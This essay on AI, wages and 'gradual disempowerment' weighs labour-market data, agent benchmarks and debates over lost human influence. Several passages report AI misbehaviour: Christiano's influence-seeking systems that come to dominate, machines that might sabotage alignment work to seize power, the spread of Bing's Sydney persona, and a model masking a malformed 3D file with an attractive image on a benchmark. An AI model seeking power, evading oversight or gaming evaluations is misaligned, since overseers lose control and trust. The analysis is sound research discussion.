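Machines can also add to the supply of the things they compete for, as tractors did with cropland when they replaced horses and mules. A farm horse needed about three acres of cropland for its feed, and the cropland used for horses and mules fell from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960. Farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people, and Olmstead and Rhode think this almost certainly lowered crop prices.

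AI might do the same by improving crops, desalinating water or making solar power cheap enough to grow food indoors. Data centres take up a tiny part of the land, so land is not a serious constraint at today's scale. The objection fails only if machines' demand grows faster than the supply they create, and fast growth could make that happen sooner than one would expect. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly 9,000 times the energy people now use. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would reach that limit in about 450 years. At the 18% growth that Korinek and Suh's economy settles into after full automation, it would take about 50 years, and at Hanson's 45%, about 20.

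These are not forecasts, because output could grow faster than energy use. They show that the scarce-resources argument is weak for the next few years but much stronger if machines make the economy grow ten times as fast. Food and housing could also become expensive in particular places long before any global shortage.

### Who receives the rent

Rising rents also raise landowners' income. Suppose villagers own the land in equal shares, and each earns 9 from work and 1 from rent. If machines then lower the wage to 5 and raise rent to 20 a head, each villager has 25 instead of 10. As in Restrepo's no-AGI zone, people who own both their labour and enough land could always go on farming as before.

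Someone who owns no land can't do this. A landless labourer in the village used to earn 9 and now earns 5. If it costs 8 to live there, the labourer can no longer afford to stay, although the village has become much richer. The argument that people gain from wages and rents together is therefore correct about the total, but it doesn't hold for anyone who lives on wages alone.

Hanson's optimism about human incomes also applies only to the average. *What the Future Holds*, a blog post restating his view, says that wages would fall to subsistence for people and robots alike, but that people would consume much more because they would own much more than their own labour. A basic income or widely held shares in the machines could extend this gain to everyone, but growth alone would not bring about either.

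### Work that people want a person to do

People who own nothing could still earn a living if others wanted a human to do the work. One claim is that people would pay for a human nurse, priest or singer even if a machine were just as good. Westlake instead expects care and creative work to stay human because they require skills that are hard for robots to develop. That protection ends when robots develop those skills.

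Such a preference would change Hanson's result completely. He suggests that there may be status in being served by a real person. If 5% of output always went to human labour for this reason, wages would rise with the economy again, and the economy would take 27 months to double instead of 18. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* makes a similar point about technology: machines may be able to produce everything without people and still produce more with them. One formula that works this way is

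*output* = *K* + √(*K* × *L*)

Suppose 10,000 machines and 100 workers produce an output of 11,000, and each worker adds 5. With a million machines and the same 100 workers, each worker adds 50. Wages therefore rise tenfold, although labour's share of output falls from about 4.5% to 0.5%.

Korinek and Suh call jobs that society keeps for people "nostalgic", and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They show that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing. But they describe how the jobs could disappear. If machines became much fairer judges, it might be hard to justify leaving defendants to biased human ones. Worshippers might be unable to tell a robot priest from a human if it understood people well enough and made just enough mistakes. A preference for people is safest where buyers can check that a person is doing the work, as at a live match or concert.

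In *The Handmade Effect* (2015), Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer found that people like a product more when they believe somebody made it by hand. Their participants paid more for handmade gifts when they wanted to express love than when they wanted the best product for the money. Horses benefited from a similar preference. The United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, more than in 1960, and almost all were for recreation. That was only about a fifth of the number on farms in 1918.

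It is much less clear that this preference could support most workers. Suppose a shopper will pay $12 for a handmade mug when a factory mug costs $10, so the potter's touch is worth $2 to her. If the factory mug's price falls to 10 cents, she will pay only $2.10 for the handmade one. Experiments with today's prices can't show how much people would pay for human work if the alternative were almost free. People might well spend more on human work as they got richer, but many spend very little on live music now that recordings are cheap.

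People who buy human services also need an income. Ricardo noticed that when a clothier dismisses his workers, the farmers who fed them lose customers. Suppose a town has 1,000 workers, who can earn money only by selling human services, and machine owners with a total income of $90 million. If everyone spends 10% of their income on human services, the owners spend $9 million, the workers spend $1 million on each other's services, and wages total $10 million, or $10,000 each. If the owners spend only 1% while the workers still spend 10%, wages fall to $1,000 each. If the owners spend nothing, the workers can't support themselves by serving each other, because only 10% of their pay comes back to them as wages each time they spend it.

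Demand for human work can survive the loss of most wages, but only if the owners of machines keep buying it. If their income grew tenfold and they still spent 10% of it on human work, each worker would earn $100,000. Ricardo saw that this made workers dependent on the tastes of the rich. He concluded that workers should want landlords and capitalists to spend like "an ancient baron", on many servants, rather than on carriages and fine furniture.

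## What the labour market shows so far

Economists have had a few years to look for early signs of redundancy since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Which signs count depends on the kind of redundancy they mean.

The labour share would fall if labour were becoming dispensable, as it does in Restrepo's small economy, but it can also fall for other reasons. In the United States it dropped by several percentage points in the decade after 2000, and economists still dispute how much of the drop was due to machines, imports or the market power of large firms. A low share wouldn't prove that workers were dispensable either, because essential work can be badly paid, like the safety check at the pump company.

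If labour were becoming unviable, pay in jobs that machines can do would fall towards the cost of living. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so employment might fall first. Detrimental labour is the hardest to detect, because payroll records don't show why a job disappeared. When a company closes its help desk, the staff's work was detrimental only if the company did so because software answers customers better. The company may instead have switched to software that is worse but cheaper, or run out of money.

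### Fewer jobs for young workers

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. They found no evidence of widespread job losses.

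Between 2022 and 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, they would have had about 110 young workers in 2026 for every 100 in 2022. They had about 89, a shortfall of 19%. The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

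This loss is large for the people concerned but small for the economy. Workers of this age make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them were in exposed jobs in 2022. The 21 missing workers in every 100 exposed jobs therefore amount to at most about 1.2% of the sample's total employment.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay changed little with exposure, though the records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares.

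Counts of layoffs miss most of the change. Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. American employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so the cuts attributed to AI were about 1% of the total for those six months. Even the count of AI job cuts is hard to interpret, because a company short of money may prefer to tell investors that it is adopting AI.

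Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. In some occupations people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, and in others they mostly use it to help with their own work. Employment of the youngest workers fell by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over, but showed no such fall as use for help increased. Workers over 40 did slightly better where use for help was common. One possible reason is that AI replaces knowledge people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate brings to a job. Experienced workers also know things they learned by doing the work.

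### Remote work and other explanations

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work, rather than AI, may be the real cause of the fall in junior hiring. Beginners learn partly by sitting near people who know the job, so an employer whose staff work from home has less reason to hire them. Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Exposure to AI, considered alone, is associated with a fall in junior hiring. But when they estimated the effects of AI and remote work together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

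The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because they fall mostly on the same jobs. A junior analyst can write a report at home, and Claude can write it too. In the ADP data, only two of the occupations that people can do from home are among the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI. But some workers, such as receptionists and bank tellers, have to be on site even though their tasks are fairly exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people in such jobs hadn't kept pace with other on-site workers. This counts against remote work as the only cause, although banks were employing fewer tellers well before ChatGPT.

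Brynjolfsson and colleagues also applied Lambert and Schindler's method, as closely as they could, to the ADP records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They think the results differ because of the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and classified hires by the seniority of the role instead of by age.

Other research supports the remote-work explanation. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in remote-work occupations than among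 others, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB that junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT came out, so something else must have started the decline. Few firms could have replaced anyone with AI that early. In September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*. (Far more firms use it now, but the bureau changed its question in November 2025, so the increase is hard to measure.) The Stanford team conceded in a follow-up report in February 2026 that meaningful effects of AI might have begun as late as 2024, according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026).

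The payroll records suggest more than one cause. Young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose about 13 percentage points during the pandemic relative to the least exposed jobs, then fell about 30. By late 2022, the first 13 points of the fall had only returned relative employment to its 2018 and 2019 level. The other 17 points came over the next three and a half years, and the end of a pandemic boom can't explain them. Remote work could, if firms were slow to change how they hire, but AI fits the timing at least as well because AI systems were improving and spreading throughout those years.

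*Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, in Deming's newsletter Forked Lightning, suggests that remote work may have made junior jobs easier to automate. It split them into separate tasks that machines could read, and AI could then take over the routine ones. If so, the effects of remote work and AI on junior jobs are hard to separate.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested how much of the gap other differences between occupations could explain. The table compares employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from November 2022 to June 2026, at firms in the data since 2018. The ranges come from the paper's standard errors.

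| Differences allowed for | Gap in percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 | −1 to 19 |
| All of these | 8 | −3 to 19 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, but adjusting for education halves it, from 18 to 9. This could mean that something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It could also mean that AI is best at what people learn in school, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 as the ends of a range, and don't claim to have measured what AI caused.

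The gap may also be much smaller nationally. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in a large national survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The ADP sample has too many large firms and too many exposed occupations to represent the whole economy. The survey figures stop in 2024, so they can't show whether the national gap has widened since.

Unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* takes this as a sign that AI is probably not responsible. That inference assumes AI mostly threatens graduates, but in the ADP data, young workers also lost ground in exposed occupations where few people have degrees. Similarly, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which uses American survey data, finds that the decline in exposed occupations falls on young workers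 without a degree. Graduates in those occupations earned about 2.6% more an hour after inflation, although their unemployment rate rose by about half a percentage point.

Evidence from other countries is mixed too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a Danish study that found no discernible link between AI and total employment, and a British one that found that firms highly exposed to AI slowed hiring, particularly of junior staff. Together, these studies make it likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some jobs, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. None of them shows that human work in general is losing its value.

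### AI agents on paid jobs

Tests of AI on real jobs may give earlier warning of job losses than payrolls do, because employers can hardly replace people with systems that can't do the work. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that freelancers on the website Upwork had completed, including animations, floor plans and data analysis. Half of the projects took a person more than 11.5 hours. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, trained evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

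When the index launched, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than eight months later. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and published a score of 41.3% for it, about twice the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

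A score published by a model's own developer calls for some caution, and scores depend heavily on who does the judging. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on two recent models, it passed between two and three times as many projects as human evaluators did. One of those models, GPT-5.5, had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its actual 3D model was malformed, which an evaluator could notice only by opening the 3D file.

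Even if genuine, a success rate of 15.8% would save a client less than 15.8% of the cost, because the client would also pay for failed attempts. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. A client who spent that much every time would pay about $949 for each acceptable result, while the freelancers charged $633 on average. At a success rate of 41.3% with the same spending, an acceptable result would cost $363, well below that average but still above the $200 for the median project. Many attempts cost less than the limit, so the real figures would be lower. Someone would also have to work out which results were acceptable.

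The index leaves out work that requires talking to clients. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are well defined and largely self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole profession. A freelance designer, for example, also has to find customers and work out what they want when the customers themselves don't know.

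*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models scored 65% on average in October. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard for an employee. Work that meets two-thirds of the requirements may save a colleague hours or may be useless until someone redoes it.

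Freelancers have already felt some effects. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Another study it cites found that demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24%. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. Both companies have an interest in that finding, and it doesn't show that the writers who lost work are getting these projects.

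### What future figures could settle

None of this can show what human work will be worth in the long run. Restrepo's result is about an economy with AGI and abundant compute, but today's agents fail most freelance projects and compute is still scarce. High employment now is consistent with his theory and with the opposite view that some essential tasks will always need people. Rising wages would not rule out a later collapse, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages can rise a long way first.

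Job losses may also be easier to see than gains. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that losses show up before job creation, and uses American records since 1978 to separate employment in existing firms from employment in firms that entered later. The ADP sample follows firms that existed in 2021, so it leaves out jobs at newer ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP's data includes few very small firms.

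The dispute about young workers should be the easiest to settle. If remote work or the end of the pandemic boom is the main cause, the gap should stop widening as hiring practices stabilize, and on-site jobs should recover whether or not AI can do them. If AI is the main cause, the gap should keep growing in on-site jobs too, and spread to workers in their thirties as AI systems improve at tasks that now require experience. It should also be wider at firms that use AI heavily than at similar firms that don't, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

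Judging whether human work will remain essential in the long run needs different evidence. If a few essential tasks stay human and many people can do them, pay for those tasks should rise with output as machines take over other work, and displaced workers should find jobs doing them that pay about as well as their old ones. The labour share of income should hold up even after machines have taken over most of today's tasks. If human work is becoming dispensable, the labour share should keep falling while growth speeds up, and wages should stop following output even in jobs that machines haven't entered, because displaced workers crowd into them. A fall in the labour share without faster growth would be much weaker evidence of this, since that has happened before.

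Economists would have to compare pay with the local cost of food and housing, as well as with average prices, to find out whether human work has become unviable. Detecting detrimental labour would require records, which companies seldom publish, of how many mistakes they make with and without people checking the machines. Until then, the best clue may be what companies do where no law or customer requires a human check. If they keep paying people to check after machines have become cheap and reliable, those people are probably still adding something.

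## From unneeded labour to lost influence

The labour market does not yet show that human work in general is losing its value. But suppose we do reach Restrepo's economy, where half the workers could stop and output would barely change. People might still keep their influence, like the heir with an obedient steward, because they would have votes and many would have property.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that they could easily lose it, and for good. Their paper reasons from history and incentives and reports no experiments. The machine-learning conference ICML published a version under the label *Position*, which it uses for papers that argue for a view. The argument has six steps:

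1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If machines take over the work and thought, the systems no longer need people, and votes and purchases lose force as well.
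4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and machines would pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Each system affects the others, so trouble in one spreads.
6. People therefore lose influence over all of them, perhaps permanently, and may end up unable to secure even basic needs.

All of these steps can happen while every machine does what its owner asks. Suppose the pump company tells one AI system to cut costs, and it moves the factory's waste to the cheapest legal site, beside a river. The company tells another system to win over legislators, and it gets the pollution limits relaxed. A news site tells its system to keep readers on the page, and it shows them football instead of reports on water quality because they prefer football. In the past, the company would also have needed a few hundred local people to run the factory, and they could have threatened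 to stop work if it polluted their drinking water.

| System | How people control it deliberately | Why it has needed people |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Purchases, boycotts, strikes, choice of employer | They do most of the work and most of the spending |
| State | Votes, protests, lawsuits | They pay taxes and serve as soldiers, police and officials |
| Culture | Teaching, criticism, choosing what to read and watch | They create ideas, believe them and pass them on |

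It is hard to test how much of people's influence comes from being needed, because nobody has seen a society that could do without them. A government may build schools because voters want them or because it needs engineers, and when both are true, it is hard to tell from the schools how much each reason mattered.

### Christiano's slow catastrophe

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described a similar decline six years earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He told a story in two parts instead of the usual one, in which a malicious AI system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. In the first part, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure. A police force, for example, can reduce the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by making crimes harder to report, and a system rewarded for lowering the number will use whichever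 works. In the second part, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, and these eventually dominate and cause sudden breakdowns.

Human institutions also chase what is easy to measure. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarises Christiano as claiming that machine learning makes the gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals much wider. The critic doubts this is likely enough to worry about.

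Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to reverse such changes. By then, he said, almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world would not want to reverse them, and most of these "people" would be AI systems.

Christiano described machines that pursue the wrong goals because nobody managed to specify the right ones. Kulveit and colleagues make the bolder claim that people could lose influence even if each machine does roughly what its developer wants. Their argument is therefore harder to answer with better engineering, but it also relies more on claims about economics and politics.

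### In the economy

A strike works by stopping work that others need, so it would achieve little in Restrepo's economy. Workers also influence companies by refusing to join them. Suppose a firm that dumps toxic waste at night needs ten drivers, and each wants an extra $20,000 a year to keep quiet about it. Their scruples add $200,000 a year to the cost of dumping, which may be enough to make legal disposal cheaper. Driverless lorries would remove that cost, and the drivers would lose their influence even if nobody intended it.

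People can also become less useful before machines are ready to replace them. A student who expects machines to do accounting by the time she graduates will study something else, and an accounting firm that expects the same won't train new accountants. Both decisions are sensible, but if the machines turn out to be late or unreliable, fewer people will be able to do the work or check it, and the firm will have a stronger reason to rely on the machines anyway.

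*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that none of this transfers wealth to machines. Owners are human, so the income that workers lose goes to other people. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from copies would push their pay down to the cost of the computing they run on, leaving them nothing to save or spend.

In the comments, a critic objects that the same argument would apply to companies. Competition pushes their revenue down towards their costs too, yet some earn more than they spend and grow for decades. He adds that a machine's own consumption could be hard to tell from a business expense. A data centre that an AI system builds for its own purposes looks the same in the accounts as one built to serve customers, so a tax on machines' spending might miss it. The post's author finds this interesting, but still expects the economy to serve whoever has money to spend.

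That is a good reply to anyone who thinks machines must end up rich, but it offers little to people who have only their labour. By the post's own account, wages disappear and economic power is concentrated among the fraction of humanity that owns capital.

### In the state

Suppose schooling a child costs a government $150,000 and raises the taxes the child will later pay by $250,000. A government that cared only about revenue would fund the schooling. If machines did most of the work and schooling raised the child's future taxes by only $10,000, the same government would stop funding it. Schooling would then depend entirely on voters, who could still require the government to pay for it.

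Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their citizens' money, labour and military service. They think this also helps explain what happened in South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in public education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later.

Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army. He can't treat his soldiers' families too badly, and the soldiers can refuse an order. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow gave up within three days, after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. An automated army would have no relatives among the protesters. Machines could also watch everyone at once and predict protests, so a government might never have to order anyone to shoot.

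Officials also restrain the state, because they interpret rules as they apply them and can be lenient when a rule produces an absurd result. If AI systems draft the laws, apply them and advise the politicians who vote on them, the law could become so complicated that citizens need a machine to tell them what it requires. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* says this is fine as long as the machines act in people's interests, and that most problems of oversight would be solved if everyone had an AI system to represent their political interests. That depends on who provides the system, because people who understand the law only through an adviser can't easily check the advice, just as a minister who signs whatever officials draft can't easily check the drafts.

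The weakest part of this history is the link between being needed and having a say. Sugar planters badly needed workers, and enslaved them. After the Black Death made labour scarce in Europe, wages rose in England, but over the following centuries lords in much of eastern Europe tied peasants more tightly to the land. Being needed gives people influence only if they can withhold their work, or if they work much better when they are willing. Many people therefore never had the protection that machines would remove. Machines would also remove a motive for oppression, since nobody enslaves people whose work is worthless, but they would also remove the need to keep workers alive, which even slave owners had.

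### In culture

Some ideas spread even though they harm the people who hold them. Until now the harm has been limited, because only people could pass ideas on, and an idea that destroyed its believers lost the people who would spread it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that requires celibacy, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have only a handful today. If machines can also create ideas and pass them on, an idea could keep spreading after it had ruined everyone who believed it.

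Something like this has happened on a small and harmless scale. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, defensive personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, fall into the same behaviour after a few lines of prompting. People still did much of the work of spreading Sydney, because they found it entertaining.

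*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that human culture has so far had to keep people alive and productive, and that this constraint could disappear. But it predicts that people will keep control as consumers. People absorbed in harmful content would visibly do badly, others would copy those who were flourishing, and hardly anyone with money would pay for a culture that promoted their deaths.

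In a reply to the post, Kulveit says this treats what people want as fixed, when culture largely determines it. He points to anonymous X accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who often live on what their posts earn. He thinks these accounts influence Elon Musk's views, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people running them. The post's author replies that Musk is still exceptionally productive, and that people would own the machines that make the culture. A co-author answers that people already run clickbait businesses, and that their owners would tell their machines to make money by whatever works.

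Another commenter argues, more encouragingly, that groups that want people to stay in charge might fund only 1% of the machines that produce content and still compete with the other 99%. The French court read the philosopher Voltaire, who mocked it, because hardly anyone who flattered the aristocracy was as witty. If AI makes wit cheap, a small budget could buy content nearly as engaging as any other, and people would choose these groups' content because they enjoyed its message more. This works only if an audience can get enough entertainment from either side and is free to switch.

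### When one repair strains another

Each worry has an easy answer that relies on another system, but together the answers are circular. If wages vanish, the state can redistribute income. If the state stops listening, voters and the press can restrain it. If machines shape what voters think, the state can regulate the machines. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but the last relies on the same state that voters are supposed to restrain.

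Redistribution is the clearest example. Suppose Ana used to pay $20,000 a year in tax and now receives $40,000 a year from a tax on machines. She may be better off, but the government, which used to lose money if she stopped working or left the country, would now save money if she left. It can also threaten to stop her payments, and she has nothing comparable to withhold. Someone who lives on such payments may go hungry if they stop, whereas a worker who loses her savings can live on her wages while she rebuilds them.

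Protecting culture has a similar drawback, because a government that decides which machine-made messages are too manipulative gains power over what citizens hear about the government itself. Giving voters more direct power would weaken the state's hold over them, but it would also let a clever propagandist change the law more quickly. Companies have used their profits to influence both politics and culture before, as the tobacco industry did for decades with legislators and public attitudes to smoking.

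*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the question of why these links wouldn't help people instead. The three systems work fairly well now, so when one starts to fail, the others could pull it back. The links allow either outcome, and which is more likely depends on whether the systems tend to fail together. If each had, for illustration, a 20% chance of failing people, and the chances were independent, all three would fail together only 0.8% of the time. But if the systems have served people mainly because they needed them, the same machines could end that need in all three, and the chance of failing together could be close to 20%. The case for mutual collapse is therefore only as strong as the claim that needing people is what has kept each system serving them.

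### What oil states suggest

Some governments already get much of their income without needing most of their citizens to produce it. Political scientists call a country that relies largely on payments from abroad, such as oil revenue, a *rentier state*. Kulveit and colleagues use such states as their main example of what happens when a government depends less on its people. Such a government doesn't have to tax its citizens, so they have less reason to demand a say, and it can pay the elite and the army to stay loyal.

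Drago and Laine (2025) build on the comparison in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays. They expect companies to first stop hiring beginners, then lay off increasingly senior staff. In their account, governments and companies lose their reason to invest in ordinary citizens as machines become more important to production than people. Those who already hold power keep it, and nobody else can work their way up because work no longer pays.

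The evidence on oil is less settled than the comparison suggests. In 2001 Michael Ross analysed 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even outside the Middle East. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil producers differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. They followed countries over long periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for them to become less democratic as oil and mining grew. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hold back democracy after the 1970s, when governments took over oil industries whose profits had mostly gone to foreign companies.

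If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effects of automation depend a lot on who receives the money the machines earn. A government that owned the machines, or taxed them heavily, would resemble an oil state. If a few companies kept most of the profits, the government would depend on those companies, and citizens might worry more about lobbying than about a government that could fund itself without them.

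Norway, the usual exception, had been a democracy for generations when oil companies found its first big field in 1969, and it puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad. Botswana has held regular elections since independence in 1966 while relying largely on diamonds for income. These cases suggest that institutions can survive sudden wealth if they are in place first, which is encouraging for countries that are already democracies when advanced AI arrives.

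A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* warns against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons such as that between Norway and the Congo, because the two differ in far more than the quality of their institutions. Norway is also a poor test of what happens when people are no longer needed. Oil and gas make up roughly a fifth of its economy, and most adults have jobs and pay high taxes. Norway shows that a democracy can cope with oil, but its government has always needed its citizens' work and taxes.

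Kuwait is a closer parallel. Its citizens pay no income tax, most employed citizens work for the government, and foreigners do nearly all the work in private companies. Kuwaitis live well, but in May 2024 the emir suspended parliament for up to four years, and the country kept running. In the terms used earlier, its citizens are well served but have limited influence, and they can't easily take control back.

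Gulf rulers share their wealth partly because they fear unrest. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of new spending on housing, wages and benefits. An oil state still needs human police and soldiers, who might change sides. A state with automated security forces would have less to fear, so predictions based on today's oil states may make the future look better than it would be.

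The comparison can also make the future look too static. Oil keeps much of its value if its owner does nothing, while the owner of an AI system has to keep improving it or lose customers to rivals. The commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* also finds it implausible that AI could take every job and leave society otherwise unchanged. To him, the story seems to depend on progress stopping when machines can do everything but are not yet dangerous.

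### Whether the machines would have to collude

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, the economist Tyler Cowen calls this one of the smarter arguments he has seen, but says he is "very far from convinced". He asks when humans were ever in control. Yet people can influence an outcome that nobody directs, as the coffee trade showed, so they can also lose that influence even if they never exercised it as a group.

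Cowen objects more persuasively that any individual already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies hardly ever unite to exploit anyone except extreme criminals. He sees no reason to expect AI systems to unite against people either. He thinks American and Chinese systems are unlikely to collude, and because people could copy DeepSeek's Chinese model very cheaply, he expects AI to have many owners and checks and balances to last.

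Competition protects people only as long as somebody wants what they offer. In a district with a hundred farms whose owners don't collude, a landless labourer can leave a farmer who pays too little and work for another. But if all hundred farmers buy combine harvesters, she has nobody left to work for, even though they still don't collude. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of loss, in which many separate decisions go the same way because everyone faces the same incentives.

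Cowen's argument is much stronger against a single ruler or machine taking everything. With many owners, people treated badly in one place may find help in another, and a rival may expose what a company is hiding. These protections would be valuable even if nobody needed people's labour.

### Whether a few people would gain the power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of the argument as an account of how most people could lose influence, but doubts that everyone would. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If the machines are truthful and do what these people want, the leaders will learn that they are about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to agree on how to prevent it. Its guess is that a world where all humans lose power even though the machines are aligned is about a tenth as likely as one where a few people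 hold extreme power or misaligned machines cause a catastrophe.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) also worries about a future in which human-level AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. He treats this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI could also bring abundance and more freedom than people have ever had.

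Kulveit replies to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that leaders often serve the institutions they are supposed to lead. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs for medieval kings. Those kings had a lot of say over the taxes and spent the money themselves. Today's king has practically no say, although the name has hardly changed. If governments build AI systems to serve the state instead of its president, the president could end up with similarly little say.

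Another commenter objects that kings did not quietly become irrelevant. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. If presidents are like kings, we should expect a violent struggle, which the machines would have to win. The commenter allows that persuasion may also have contributed, since most of the best writers were not aristocrats and some aristocrats were sincerely persuaded to give up power.

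A co-author suggests that leaders might also give up control willingly. A ruler might agree to let his AI system take over after a hundred years in exchange for wealth and power until then. Once a few rulers accept such a deal, the others need the same advantages to keep up. Cooperation could also fail because there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains.

The two sides also disagree about how obedient the machines would be. The post's author thinks a world of slightly misaligned machines is unlikely to last. People can set millions of the machines to work on improving alignment, unless they are misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which is the more familiar danger of AI seizing power. The co-author replies that safe machines may also be slower or less capable, so companies could know how to build them and still sell less safe ones, as in the pump makers' trap.

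For everyone else, rule by a handful of owners would still differ from rule by nobody in an important way, because the owners could change their minds, share their wealth or be persuaded by their children. No one could persuade a system that had stopped responding to people.

### Whether people would put up with it

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests dealing with the decline as it happens, since it would be gradual. By then people would understand it better and have powerful AI to help them, and if everyone were losing basic necessities, everyone would want to stop it. This approach works if the damage becomes obvious while people can still act. Christiano's warning about changes that nobody can roll back is a reason to doubt that they could, and people who are getting richer may not see any damage.

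Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that people would notice they were losing influence and fight back. He complains that accounts of gradual loss include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. He also expects countries to take different paths because, for example, the European Union regulates markets more heavily and protects workers better than the United States does.

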